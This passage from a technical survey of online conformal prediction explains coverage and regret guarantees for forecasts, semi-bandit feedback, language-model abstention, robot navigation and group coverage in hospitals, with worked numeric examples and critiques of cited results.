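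*U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) introduces a measure designed to rule this out. A proper scoring rule, such as squared error, is a penalty on a stated probability that is lowest on average when the forecaster states the true one. The U-calibration error is the forecaster's largest regret, over all proper scoring rules with bounded penalties, against always stating the overall frequency. The paper proves that every user who trusts the forecasts has low regret if and only if the U-calibration error is low. The two are linked because such a user's loss, as a function of the forecast, is itself a proper scoring rule.

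Fully calibrated forecasts also give all users low regret, but no algorithm can guarantee calibration error that grows more slowly than about T^0.528. U-calibration error can grow as slowly as √T, the usual rate for regret when the user's costs are known. Zhang and colleagues liken their Bayesian method to U-calibration because one estimated distribution gives low pinball regret at every coverage level. Utilities with different shortfall prices could therefore use the same distribution.

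Low regret in this sense means only that a user does about as well as they would have with the best fixed action. *High-Dimensional Prediction for Sequential Decision Making* (Noarov, Ramalingam and colleagues, 2023) guarantees low swap regret, which here means regret measured separately for each action the user takes. Its forecasts are unbiased on each group of rounds in which the user takes the same action.

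To see why this is enough, suppose that storm forecasts average 30% over the days when a harbour closes, and that storms arrive on 30% of those days. The expected costs of closing and of staying open, calculated from the forecasts, are then correct on average over those days. Closing had the lower expected cost on each day, so on average it was cheaper than staying open would have been. The argument works for any table of costs, provided the forecast gives a probability for every outcome.

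This approach requires one condition for each user and action, whereas the number of conditions for full calibration grows exponentially with the number of outcomes. The algorithm needs a list of possible loss tables, but its regret bound grows only with the logarithm of the list's length. *Forecasting for Swap Regret for All Downstream Agents* (Roth and Shi, 2024) removes the need for the list and achieves the √T rate when the forecast is a single number. *Improved Multi-Dimensional Forecasting for Swap Regret* (Rivkin, Deo-Campo Vuong and colleagues, 2026) achieves a rate of about √(kT) for two-dimensional outcomes and users with k actions. It keeps the √T growth in higher dimensions, but with a much longer running time.

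Swap regret compares a user only with fixed replacements of its actions, not with every other way of using the forecasts. *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues, 2025) shows that a cautious user still has no reason to deviate from best responding to the forecasts. If the user knows only that the forecasts are unbiased for each of its actions, best responding maximizes its worst-case expected payoff over the distributions consistent with that knowledge.

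These results are for risk-neutral users, who care about average loss. These users get low regret without telling the forecaster anything, but they get no limit on how often things go badly, because a rare disaster can be worth risking on average. Prediction sets provide that limit, but they don't show which outcomes in the set are more likely, a drawback that *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) stresses. Each user also needs a set that suits their own payoffs. Kiyani and colleagues left open whether one forecast could serve many risk-averse users with different payoffs.

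One forecast can support both guarantees if the rules for building prediction sets are known in advance. Noarov and colleagues also make each label's probability unbiased over the rounds in which a given rule includes that label in its set. The sum of the forecast probabilities of the labels in each set then matches the set's actual coverage on average, even on adversarial sequences.

### Choosing sets by their effect on decisions

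*Online Conformal Prediction Methods for Sequential Loss Minimization* (Wang, Zhou and Dobriban, 2026) combines a coverage guarantee with decision costs. It starts from the problem that best response is sensitive to forecast errors near the probability at which the best action changes. If protection costs 10 and a storm causes damage of 100, a user following best response pays for protection whenever the forecast is above 10%. If the forecast is 15% but the true probability is 5%, the user pays 10 to avoid an expected loss of 5.

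Their method, Decision-Aware Online Conformal Prediction (DCP), works as follows in each round:

1. It forms several candidate sets, from small to large, and shifts all their thresholds by a common offset.
2. For each set, it finds an action that guards against the worst outcome inside, with an allowance for outcomes outside based on their estimated probabilities.
3. It uses the set whose action looks cheapest.
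4. After the outcome, it updates the offset by ACI's rule and corrects the estimated probabilities.

The offset guarantees coverage on every data sequence, with an error that shrinks like 1/T, but the decision-regret bound depends on the quality of the forecasts. One version of DCP judges the candidate actions by their expected cost under the forecast. Its average regret relative to a user who knows the true probabilities is at most the largest possible loss times the average forecast error, plus a term for good actions that no candidate set leads to. In the storm example, the forecast is off by 0.1 for "storm" and 0.1 for "no storm", a total error of 0.2, and the largest avoidable loss is 90. The bound allows a regret of 18 per day, which is more than protection costs.

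A second version judges actions by their worst-case loss. It relies less on the forecasts but can be too cautious. DCP can run both versions and choose between them at random, favouring the one with lower past losses. Its expected total loss then exceeds that of the better version by at most order √T on every sequence.

Wang and colleagues tested DCP on price spikes in South Australia's electricity market, consumer complaints, air quality in Beijing and floods on the Mississippi. In all four tests, DCP had a lower average decision loss than best response, rules based on ACI and DtACI sets, and the forecasts of Noarov and colleagues.

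However, DCP's coverage guarantee is little evidence that its actions are safe. When several sets lead to actions with equally low losses, DCP picks the smallest set if it has had fewer misses than the target allows, and the largest otherwise. It can therefore meet its coverage target largely through rounds where the choice of set doesn't affect the action.

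## What can be guaranteed when outcomes are seen only some of the time?

The electricity utility learns each day's peak demand regardless of the range it announced. In many other settings, the feedback a system receives depends on its action. If a search tool shows a user ten documents, the user can identify the right one only if it is among the ten. Otherwise, the user can report only that the search failed.

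Researchers call this semi-bandit feedback. With the more limited bandit feedback, the system learns only whether the set contained the right answer, not which answer it was. The names come from "one-armed bandit", a slang term for a slot machine, because a gambler sees only the payout of the machine they played.

### What ACI still needs

The threshold form of ACI updates using only the miss indicator, so it works with either kind of feedback, and both its coverage bound and its regret bound still hold. When only hits and misses are seen, an auditor could count the misses but couldn't calculate the regret, because the size of each miss is unknown. UP-OCP also needs only the hits and misses. Split conformal prediction, the Bayesian method, DtACI and SAOCP all need the true score in every round.

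The original form of ACI also needs the true scores, because it uses quantiles of past scores. Recording only the visible scores biases these quantiles downward, because the missing scores are the largest. If a tool repeatedly set its threshold at the 90% quantile of the latest batch of visible scores, its coverage would fall from 90% to 81% and then to 73%.

### A cautious quantile for i.i.d. data

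Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2024), in *Stochastic Online Conformal Prediction with Semi-Bandit Feedback*, correct this bias for i.i.d. data. Their method, semi-bandit prediction sets (SPS), works as follows:

1. Begin by showing every candidate.
2. After a hit, record the true score. After a miss, record the current threshold in its place.
3. Take the quantile of the record at level 1−α plus a safety margin of √(log T/t).
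4. Use this quantile as the next threshold if it is lower than the current one. Otherwise, keep the current threshold.

The substitution in step 2 is harmless as long as the threshold is at or above the right one. The method then needs only the number of scores that exceed the right threshold, not by how much they exceed it.

With probability at least 1 − 2/T, the threshold never drops below the correct one, so coverage is at least 1−α in every round. The threshold is most conservative early on. With a 90% target and 10,000 rounds, the margin exceeds 10 percentage points for the first 921 rounds, so the tool shows every document. By the last round, the margin is 3 points and the tool uses the 93% quantile.

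SPS also has a regret bound of order √(T log T) against the best fixed threshold. The loss may be any function that changes smoothly with coverage, which rules out set size. If the loss is the distance between coverage and its target, the bound is over 1,200 for 10,000 rounds. Showing every document in every round would give a regret of 1,000, so the bound becomes useful only on longer records.

Ge and colleagues tested SPS on photographs with 1,000 possible labels, on reserve prices in simulated auctions, and on document retrieval, where each question had one right document and 50 irrelevant ones. Each test had a 90% target and ran for 10,000 rounds, and the results are averages of five runs. In all three tests, SPS never had a threshold below the right one and had the lowest regret. However, the loss weighted undercoverage 100 times as heavily as overcoverage, which favours a cautious method.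 The original form of ACI, updated only with visible scores, fell short of the target in all three tests. ACI in threshold form with shrinking steps reached the target, but more slowly than SPS.

SPS can't recover from drift, because its threshold never rises. If users start asking harder questions, it keeps missing too often.

### Thresholds as slot machines

Yang, Kim and Park (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-Bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization*, drop the i.i.d. assumption and let an adversary choose each outcome in response to all the earlier prediction sets. They adapt the bandit algorithm EXP3.P, treating each candidate threshold as an arm. The algorithm draws a threshold at random each round, favouring those with lower estimated losses. To correct for uneven sampling, it gives more weight to results from thresholds it rarely draws.

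A search tool gets more information per round than a gambler does. When its set contains the right document, the tool can work out which other thresholds would also have included it. If the set misses the document, every lower threshold would have missed it too. Yang and colleagues call the use of this extra information "unlocking".

Their loss is different from the pinball loss. A miss costs 1 − α + α² and a success costs α(2 − α), plus a small penalty for larger sets. With a 10% target miss rate, that is 0.91 for a miss and 0.19 for a success. The set of all labels never misses, so its loss is 0.19 in every round, apart from the size penalty. Each miss therefore adds 0.72 to the regret against always showing everything. If R is the regret and c is the average size penalty saved by showing smaller sets, then

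miss rate ≤ (R/T + c)/0.72.

Low regret under the new loss implies coverage, because every miss adds the same large loss and one available action is certain to avoid it. Low pinball regret doesn't imply coverage, because a near miss adds almost no loss. In the earlier example, where half-widths of 95 and 195 MW always just miss, the new loss would be 0.91 per day, against 0.19 for the widest range. Over 10,000 days, the regret would be about 7,200 before the size penalty.

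The paper's lemma limits the miss rate's excess over α to the average regret plus an extra term. But as defined, the extra term includes the same excess, which cancels from both sides, so the lemma doesn't limit misses. The inequality above, which follows from an earlier line of the same proof, does limit them, but its upper limit on the miss rate approaches zero rather than α as the regret and the size penalty shrink.

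The experimental results fit this interpretation. The table shows averages over 50 runs of 50,000 rounds each. The "shifting" test changed the score function every 10,000 rounds for the photographs, and changed the input distribution once for aircraft wing noise.

| Data | Target miss rate | Miss rate, i.i.d. | Miss rate, shifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 15% | 17.3% | 20.0% |
| Photographs | 10% | 13.1% | 15.6% |
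| Wing noise | 10% | 5.4% | 7.2% |

Lengthening the i.i.d. photograph runs with the 10% target to 70,000 rounds lowered the miss rate to 11.6%, but increased the average set size from 47 labels to 55. On the wing data, the miss rate was already below target after 30,000 rounds, at 6.2%, and was lower still after 50,000. Unlocking reduced the miss rate in the first test from 21.4% to 17.3%, though the sets were about a third smaller without it.

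Yang and colleagues compared their method with SPS and MVP. MVP received every label, and on the photographs it came closer to the target with smaller sets. The comparison left out ACI in threshold form, which needs no more feedback than their method and whose guarantee also holds against an adaptive opponent. An excess of 3.1 points over 50,000 rounds is 1,550 extra misses, whereas ACI's bound with a step of 0.05 is 21. The bandit method therefore doesn't improve on the coverage that ACI guarantees.

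### Limiting the cost of the sets

ACI's coverage guarantee doesn't limit the burden its sets impose. *Efficient Online Conformal Selection with Limited Feedback* (Gollapudi, Kollias and colleagues, 2026) adds such a limit for i.i.d. data. In its example, a ride-sharing platform decides which drivers to notify about a request. Notifying more drivers makes a match more likely but tires them with messages. The platform learns only whether a match followed and how much of a burden the notifications were.

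The method estimates the cost and success rate of each rule for picking drivers. It then uses the rule that minimizes estimated cost minus λ times estimated success rate, where λ is the weight on success. ACI's update raises λ after a failure and lowers it after a success.

Bandit algorithms usually clip a quantity like λ to a fixed range. Clipping would break ACI's summing argument, because failures that occur while λ is at its cap would not change λ, and later updates would never correct for them. Gollapudi and colleagues leave λ unclipped and assume that notifying every driver guarantees a success. When λ reaches the cap, the platform notifies every driver, so λ falls. When λ drops to zero, the platform notifies no one, and λ rises.

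The success rate then approaches its target on every data sequence. With costs between 0 and 1 and a 90% target, the cap is 10, so a step size of 0.01 allows about 1,000 more failures than the target permits, which is 10 percentage points over 10,000 rounds. On i.i.d. data, with n rules and T rounds, the total cost exceeds that of the best policy meeting the target by about √(nT), ignoring logarithmic factors. This cost guarantee doesn't extend to arbitrary data, for the same reason that no method can keep its intervals short on every sequence.

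### When a language model should decline to answer

Lee, Jung and Park (2025), in *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback*, apply a similar loss to the outputs of language models. Their system, ExAUL, answers a question only if a confidence score reaches a threshold, and otherwise returns "I don't know". Users give each answer a thumbs up or down. The system is designed to keep the share of its answers that are wrong at or below α.

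Up to a common scale, a right answer costs 0, a wrong one costs λ, and an abstention costs 1 + λα. Here λ is a fixed weight that the user sets to √T. Abstaining every time has a known total loss, so it plays the part that the set of all labels plays for Yang and colleagues. Comparing the system with it gives

wrong answers − α × answers ≤ [answers + (1 + λ) × regret]/λ.

Suppose α is 10%, and the system has a regret of 100 after 10,000 questions. If it answered them all, at most 1,201 answers can be wrong, compared with the 1,000 that the target allows. If it answered only 1,000, up to 211 can be wrong, an error rate of 21%. The guarantee is therefore weak for a system that rarely answers.

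A thumbs-down applies to every threshold at which the model would have answered, since the answer would have been the same. Using this fact reduces the regret bound for H thresholds from order √(T × H log H) to order √(T log H), which is 10 times smaller when there are 100 thresholds.

Lee and colleagues tested ExAUL with GPT-5.4 and LLaMA 3.1 on two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, and on conversations between two dialogue agents. The tests included i.i.d., shifting, interactive and adversarial data. They report that ExAUL kept the error rate under control without abstaining too often.

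### Predictions that never receive feedback

In some systems, no one ever checks a prediction after the system has acted on it. For example, a cheap safety monitor might classify most messages itself and send a few to a human expert. The only labels available then come from the expert, for messages the monitor did not classify. ACI can't run here because it never receives a miss indicator.

Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*, study this case under the following rules:

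- In each round, the system receives an input and then either outputs a prediction set or asks for the true label. It can't do both.
- After outputting a set, it learns nothing, not even whether the set contained the label.
- Asking reveals the label, but the round counts as a miss.
- An opponent fixes all the inputs and labels before the first round. The opponent may know the classifier and the algorithm but can't react to the algorithm's random choices.

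Online conformal prediction with queries (OCPQ) requests the label in a randomly chosen fraction T^(−1/3) of rounds. Each label shows how every threshold would have performed in that round. In the other rounds, OCPQ draws a threshold at random, strongly favouring those with high estimated rewards.

The threshold m runs from 0 to 1, and the set contains every label whose probability is within m of the top label's, so at m = 1 it contains all the labels. The reward is 1 − m(1 − β) if the set contains the true label, and zero after a miss or a request. The user chooses β, which acts as the coverage target. If β is 0.9, the reward is 1 for a correct single label and 0.9 for the set of all labels.

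Coverage follows in two steps. The set of all labels earns β in every round, so the best fixed threshold earns at least βT, and OCPQ earns at least βT minus its regret. No round earns more than 1, and rounds without coverage earn nothing, so the number of covered rounds is at least OCPQ's total reward. Therefore

coverage ≥ β − regret/T.

A near miss receives no more reward than a distant one, as with the loss function used by Yang and colleagues. The reward for tighter thresholds also discourages needlessly large sets.

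### The size of the shortfall

OCPQ's expected regret is at most T^(2/3) × (2√(ln M) + 1), where M is the number of thresholds. Its expected coverage is therefore at least

β − (2√(ln M) + 1)/T^(1/3).

With M = 100 thresholds, √(ln M) is 2.146, so the numerator is 5.29. For a million rounds, the denominator is the cube root of a million, or 100, so expected coverage can fall short of β by at most 5.3 percentage points. OCPQ requests about 10,000 labels over those rounds, and these requests account for one of the 5.3 points because they count as misses. A user who needs 90% coverage could set β to 0.953.

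The bound shrinks slowly. Over 10,000 rounds, it allows a shortfall of almost 25 points, and halving that takes eight times as many rounds. It also holds only on average over OCPQ's random choices. For a single run of a million rounds, the bound that holds with 95% probability is 13.7 points. If labels can arrive up to eight rounds late, running eight interleaved copies preserves the guarantee but doubles the expected shortfall. Skalse and colleagues prove that no algorithm can achieve a slower growth rate for regret under these rules.

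### Tests on images and prompts

In their image tests, Skalse and colleagues trained classifiers on one dataset and ran OCPQ on another, such as corrupted versions of the same kinds of photographs. Coverage was always above the theoretical bound and often well above β, which made the sets larger than necessary. An adaptive version estimates past coverage from the requested labels and lowers β when coverage has been too high. Its coverage was closer to the target, and its sets were smaller.

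OCPQ was also tested as a safety monitor for prompts sent to language models. A classifier sorted the prompts into one safe class and 13 kinds of risk. It was trained only on ordinary prompts, and its accuracy fell from 78.5% on ordinary test prompts to 59.1% on prompts rewritten to evade detection.

With β at 0.75 and 64 thresholds, OCPQ covered 72.1% of 6,404 rewritten prompts, and its sets averaged three classes. The bound guaranteed only 48%. OCPQ made a request instead of giving a set in about 5% of rounds, so coverage was about 76% among prompts that received a set. With eight thresholds, overall coverage rose to 77.6%, but the sets averaged almost six classes.

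ACI produced smaller sets than OCPQ at the same coverage, as expected, because it received the true label after every prediction. Skalse and colleagues call the difference surprisingly small, given that OCPQ received only about one label in twenty.

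## What do the guarantees mean for a moving robot?

A robot moving among people usually gets full feedback, because its sensors show where everyone went regardless of what it chose to do. But a long-run guarantee applies to misses counted over thousands of decisions, while a trip across a room may last 20 seconds, and a single miss can end in a collision.

### The planning loop

Many of these robots use model predictive control (MPC). They plan several steps ahead, carry out only the first step and then plan again. Suppose a delivery robot crosses a busy square and makes ten decisions a second. It makes each decision as follows.

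1. The robot observes where people are and forecasts their positions 1, 2, 3 and more steps ahead.
2. It draws a disc around each forecast position. The score is the distance between the forecast and the actual position, so the threshold is in metres. With a threshold of 0.4 m, a robot radius of 0.35 m and a body radius of 0.25 m, the robot's centre must stay at least 1 m from the forecast point.
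3. It computes the cheapest path that stays outside all the discs.
4. It takes the first step of that path.
5. It compares people's new positions with the earlier forecasts for this moment, and updates the thresholds.

Each look-ahead time has its own threshold because errors grow as the robot forecasts further ahead. Feedback is also delayed, since the robot must wait one second to score a forecast for ten steps ahead.

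If ACI returns an infinite set, the set covers the whole square, so no path exists and the robot stops. If ACI returns an empty set, the obstacle's disc disappears from the plan, and the robot may drive straight through a person's predicted position.

Designers usually limit how high and how low the threshold can go. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents* (Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) caps it at the largest error that an obstacle's limited acceleration allows. *CoCoNav* (Guo, Ni and colleagues, 2026) replaces negative thresholds with zero, so the disc around a person is always at least body size.

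### From a rate per decision to a risk per trip

At ten decisions a second, a 5% miss rate allows 1,800 misses an hour. Most are harmless, because a person can leave the disc without coming near the robot, but the miss rate doesn't show how many are dangerous.

The coverage guarantee is even less informative about a single trip, because misses can cluster. A 20-second trip has 200 decisions, so the target is 10 misses. If ACI runs in its original form, with a step of 0.05 and a setting carried over from earlier trips, the summing argument allows up to 31 misses in that trip. Of these, 22 can come in a row, lasting 2.2 seconds, in which time a pedestrian walks about 3 metres.

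A per-trip guarantee requires coverage at every step of the trip. The simplest way to get one is the union bound. The probability that at least one step fails is at most the sum of the steps' failure probabilities. A 20-step plan therefore has at least 95% joint coverage if each step fails with probability at most 5%/20 = 0.25%, which means 99.75% coverage per step. With 95% coverage per step and independent misses, all 20 steps would be covered 36% of the time.

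The union bound holds under any dependence between the steps. If misses are independent, it is barely stricter than necessary, since 99.74% coverage per step would be enough. The bound is more conservative when misses cluster, and in the extreme case where every miss falls on the same few trips, 95% per step would be enough.

Long trips also need a lot of data. Split conformal prediction needs at least 399 recorded trips to give a finite threshold at 99.75%. For an hour of driving at ten decisions a second, the same calculation gives about 720,000 trips.

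### A drone and a frisbee

Dixit and colleagues applied ACI to the planning loop, with a separate setting for each look-ahead. Their theorem concerns only the one-step-ahead forecasts, since the robot replans after each step. If the planner finds a path every time, the average probability that a step is safe is at least

1 − α − (α₁ + γ)/(γT),

where α₁ is the starting setting, γ the step size and T the number of decisions. Their stated aim was a probability of at least 1−α at every moment, but the theorem delivers only this average. It is also weak for short encounters. With α and γ both at 0.05, it guarantees 85% over one second at 20 decisions a second.

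In the simulated tests, a drone using the planner had to dodge a thrown frisbee. The planner used a half-second lookahead, and the method combined ten step sizes, as DtACI does. One comparison method estimated the forecast errors by resampling past data, and the other used a Kalman filter, which treats the errors as normally distributed. Each setting had 1,000 runs.

| Method | Feasible, 2.5% target | Avoided, if feasible | Feasible, 5% target | Avoided, if feasible |
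|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive conformal | 83.8% | 99.2% | 80.9% | 100% |
| Resampling | 87.4% | 100% | 90.3% | 100% |
| Kalman filter | 97.1% | 100% | 97.6% | 100% |

The conformal planner was the least cautious. Its closest distance to the frisbee averaged 55% to 65% of the Kalman filter planner's. The high avoidance rates exclude the runs in which the planner found no feasible path, between a sixth and a fifth of the total. The theorem doesn't apply to those runs either. Dixit and colleagues attribute these failures to sudden changes in set size when the step size is too large, and suggest adding a backup controller.

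### Calibrating on whole trips

*Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2022) does obtain a per-trip guarantee. The method gives up online updates and uses the union bound to set all the thresholds in advance from recorded trips. With probability at least 1−α, the robot keeps its distance at every step of a new trip.

This requires three assumptions. The recorded trips and the new one must be independent draws from the same distribution, although the moments within a trip can depend on one another in any way. The robot must not change how people move, and the planner must find a feasible path at every step. Even when these assumptions hold, the probability is an average over trips, so it can be lower on a crowded evening.

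In the first test, three simulated pedestrians crossed a robot's path over 20 steps, with a 95% target. The threshold for each look-ahead was the fifth largest of 2,000 calibration errors. All the forecasts made at the start of a trip stayed within their thresholds in 498 of 500 test trips (99.6%). Coverage above 95% is expected if misses cluster, because the union bound is then too strict.

The second test used CARLA, a driving simulator, with four pedestrians at an intersection. The car broke its safety distance in 1 of 100 trips. The result is encouraging, but the proof doesn't fully cover it. The trips had 60 steps, while the thresholds allowed for 30, so the union bound gives 90% rather than 95%. The researchers also used the smallest threshold found for each look-ahead and let the planner relax the distance constraint when necessary.

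*JEPA-Shield* (2026) avoids the union bound by giving each recorded trajectory a single score, its largest scaled error over all coordinates and steps. One threshold on this score covers the whole trajectory jointly. By the split conformal formula, a 95% guarantee then needs 19 recorded trajectories instead of 399. However, the guarantee doesn't hold for all the plans a planner compares. It holds for the chosen plan only if that plan is exchangeable with the calibration data, and a planner that picks the most attractive forecast may well break this condition.

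The assumption that people ignore the robot is also doubtful, since pedestrians step aside for robots or stop to look at them. *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) notes that calibrating on a crowd simulated without the robot does not account for this interaction, so it alternates between calibrating and planning.

Online updates can be combined with calibration on whole trajectories. *When World Models Lie* (2026) runs ACI with a cap set from recorded trajectories and proves a bound on the share of steps that miss in one new trajectory, if it is exchangeable with the recorded ones. The bound allows for the same start-up error as ACI, which alone is 10 percentage points over 200 steps with a 5% target and a step size of 0.05. Because the bound limits only the share of misses, a trajectory can satisfy it and still contain a miss at the worst moment.

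### Online calibration with a fallback

Recent systems therefore tend to pair online calibration with a check before each action. Guo and colleagues' planner first proposes a path, treating the discs as penalties rather than firm limits. A separate test then checks whether the path stays outside the discs. If it doesn't, the robot looks for a slower or braking manoeuvre that passes. If none passes, the robot brakes anyway and records that it had no certified action.

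Their thresholds come from a version of the conformal PID controller. They prove that the share of steps on which the robot comes too close is at most the sum of

- the target miss rate,
- a term that shrinks with time,
- the share of steps on which the robot lost track of someone,
- the share of steps with no certified action.

The shrinking term falls only like 1/log T. If the constant that sets how soon the controller saturates is 1, the term is 27 percentage points for a 40-second trip at ten decisions a second, and still 15 points after an hour. The bound gives almost no information about a trip, so the evidence for the system is its performance in tests.

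In simulation, the new planner guided a robot across a 10-metre square where 4, 8 or 12 pedestrians moved in one of three patterns. The robot reached its goal in 83 of 90 runs and collided in 2. The adaptive conformal planner of Dixit and colleagues also rarely collided, but its sets became so large that it often failed to arrive. Against an oncoming crowd of eight, it never reached the goal in time, averaging 102 seconds compared with the new planner's 39.

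A further comparison kept the new planner's design and changed only the calibration method, with eight people walking in random directions:

| Calibration | Reached goal | Collisions | Time | Path length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive conformal | 20% | 10% | 58.6 s | 21.2 m |
| Conformal controller | 100% | 20% | 28.8 s | 13.9 m |

If each row had ten runs, as in the main test, the difference in collisions is one run. The difference in arrivals is much larger and comes from the infinite sets. Guo and colleagues also deployed the system on a four-legged robot with a camera and a laser scanner, but they give collision rates only for the simulations.

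*Exposure-Window Online Occupancy Calibration and Learned Backups for Safe Navigation* (Hu, 2026) applies online calibration to a simulated drone. The threshold is the acceleration the drone must allow for in each obstacle, capped at 1 m/s². A safety filter lets the drone follow its normal controller only while it has a verified escape route to a traffic-free zone. The obstacles in these four scenarios never give way.

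| Safety method | Trips completed | Collisions | Plans with a miss | Misses on steps flown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2% | 137 | – | – |
| Simple avoidance, 0.6 m margin | 97.2% | 10 | – | – |
| Filter, worst-case acceleration | 0.7% | 0 | 0.31% | 0.002% |
| Filter, fixed calibration | 13.2% | 0 | 0.52% | 0.006% |
| Filter, online calibration | 75.7% | 0 | 17.0% | 0.093% |

Online calibration made the filter usable by raising the threshold after a sudden manoeuvre and lowering it again during steady motion. Fixed calibration had to allow for the sharpest manoeuvres at all times, so the drone rarely entered the corridor.

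The table also shows that a miss rate can be very different from a collision rate. One plan in six had a miss. But each plan had to hold for about 89 steps, and the drone replanned after 1.7 steps on average, so most of the misses fell in parts of plans that it had already discarded.

The target miscoverage rate was 1%, but the observed rate was 10% because obstacles often accelerated harder than the cap allowed. Hu's bound still holds, since it includes a term for the share of updates that hit the cap, but that share was around 19%. Hu therefore describes the absence of collisions as a statistical outcome, not a guarantee. The percentages imply 576 trips per method. If the trips were independent, zero collisions in 576 is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true collision rate as high as about 1 in 190. Simple avoidance completed far more trips but had ten collisions, so the better choice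 depends on how much harm a collision would do.

The coverage guarantee can also apply to a learned estimate of safety rather than to physical safety. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, use a neural network to estimate how safe each action is. ACI adjusts the margin by which an action must pass, and when the threshold is infinite, a learned safe policy takes control. In a simulated driving task of 1,000 steps, a fixed margin led to 140 unsafe steps and 1.16 goals reached on average. ACI with a 20% target led to 36 unsafe steps and 1.20 goals reached. However, steps are counted as unsafe based on the network's own estimate, and nothing certifies the safe policy. Huriot and colleagues call this a soft guarantee.

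Online calibration doesn't make a robot safe in an unfamiliar crowd. *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction* (2026) reports one test under conditions unlike those in training, where the adaptive method collided in 24.3% of runs, compared with 30.1% for an earlier learned planner. Under familiar conditions, the rates were 2.2% and 2.7%.

### Path cost and regret

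Robotics studies often report how caution affects performance, but usually as travel time, path length or completion rate instead of regret. Lindemann and colleagues used a cost function that penalises speed, and found that replanning at every step gave an average cost of 367, compared with 414 for following the initial plan. *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (2026) reports that an adaptive margin for automatic cruise control raised the number of safe runs from 302 to 318 out of 360, but made the ride 9% jerkier.

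Decision regret would compare the robot's path with that of a stated alternative, such as a planner that knew where everyone would go. *Safe-Ballbot* (2026) reports a similar comparison for a robot that balances on a ball. Without conformal margins, the robot collided in 7 of 30 random scenarios. With them, it had no collisions and a median clearance of 28 cm, compared with 13 cm for an oracle planner. The extra 15 cm indicates how much of the detour was due to uncertainty, but it doesn't measure the extra time or energy used.

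Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments*, do prove a regret bound. They make ACI react more strongly to harmful misses:

α(t+1) = α(t) + γ[α − eₜ(1 + βcₜ)],

where cₜ is the harm done, from 0 to 1, and β is its weight. If a feasible action always exists, the long-run share of steps that break the safety limit is at most α, and the average harm is at most α/β. With α at 0.1 and β at 10, average harm can't exceed 0.01. The regret bound, of order √T for a suitably small step, applies to a linear loss on the setting α(t). It doesn't compare the path taken with any other path, so it puts no limit on wasted time or fuel.

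They did measure the cost of the task, however. The table shows results from a standard simulation of an underpowered car on a hill, where lower values are better in every column:

| Method | Target miss rate | Safety violations | Average harm | Task cost (scaled) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACI | 10% | 5.98% | 0.00376 | −2.06 |
| Cost-aware ACI | 10% | 1.53% | 0.00079 | −1.91 |
| ACI | 1% | 0.89% | 0.00023 | −1.94 |

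At the same target, the cost-aware rule cut violations by three quarters but performed the task slightly worse. However, ordinary ACI with a 1% target did better on all three measures than the cost-aware rule with a 10% target. Much of the apparent benefit of weighing harm on this task could therefore come from greater overall caution, which a user can also get by choosing a stricter target.

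## What do the guarantees mean for patients?

A long-run coverage guarantee limits the misses over a whole record, which in a hospital covers many patients. Suppose a hospital forecasts a range for the next morning's blood glucose once for each of 10,000 patients, with a 90% coverage target. It could meet that target with 94.4% coverage for 9,000 patients and 50% for the other 1,000. If those 1,000 are the patients with kidney disease, that group accounts for half of all the misses.

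The meaning of a 90% guarantee for one patient depends on what the method averages over. A glucose sensor that forecasts its wearer's next reading every five minutes makes 2,016 forecasts a week. If ACI runs separately for this wearer, with a step of 0.05 times the largest possible error, the week's misses will be within 21 of the target of about 202, which keeps the miss rate within about one percentage point of 10%. The wearer therefore has a useful guarantee within days. But after a long calm period, ACI can miss 23 times in a row, which is almost two hours of failed ranges, perhaps during a dangerous fall in glucose.

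A hospital's coverage guarantee is an average over its patients. Each patient gets one range, which either contains the result or doesn't, so the guarantee limits how often the ranges miss across all patients, but not how likely a miss is for any one of them. Group coverage is a compromise that requires the ranges to contain the result 90% of the time within each chosen group, such as women, older patients or people with kidney disease.

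Group coverage protects only the groups on the list. Suppose the four groups in this table are equally large:

| Coverage | Under 65 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 100% | 80% |
| Men | 80% | 100% |

Women, men, younger patients and older patients all have 90% coverage, but older women have only 80%. A hospital that wants to protect older women has to list them as a separate group.

### Patients in several groups

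The hospital could run a separate copy of ACI for each group if every patient belonged to exactly one, but most belong to several. Ten yes-or-no characteristics make 1,024 combinations, so a copy for each combination would have only about ten of the 10,000 patients. The hospital could instead give each patient the widest range that any of their groups requires, but Bastani and colleagues point out that this covers too often, however much data accumulate. *Batch Multivalid Conformal Prediction* (2022) solves the problem for a fixed set of calibration data, without online updates.

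Ramalingam and colleagues extend ACI to overlapping groups with a method called group-conditional ACI (GCACI). Each group i has a number θᵢ, which starts at zero, and a patient's threshold is the sum of the numbers for all their groups. After the result arrives, each of those numbers changes by ACI's rule:

new θᵢ = old θᵢ + η(eₜ − α).

The numbers for other groups stay the same.

Suppose the largest possible error is 200 mg/dL, the step η is 10 mg/dL and α is 0.1. The number for patients aged 65 and over is 30 mg/dL, and the number for kidney disease is 12 mg/dL. A 70-year-old with kidney disease then has a threshold of 42 mg/dL. If the forecast is 150 mg/dL, the range runs from 108 to 192. A result of 205 is a miss, so both numbers rise by 9:

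| mg/dL | 65 and over | Kidney disease | Threshold for a patient in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 30 | 12 | 42 |
| After a miss | 39 | 21 | 60 |
| After a success | 29 | 11 | 40 |

The miss also widens the range for an older patient with healthy kidneys, from 30 mg/dL on either side to 39. A patient in neither group would always have a threshold of zero, so a hospital would normally add a group that contains everyone.

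Like ACI's threshold, each group's number is a tally of misses, so a value of 30 mg/dL for older patients means they have had exactly three more misses than the target allows.

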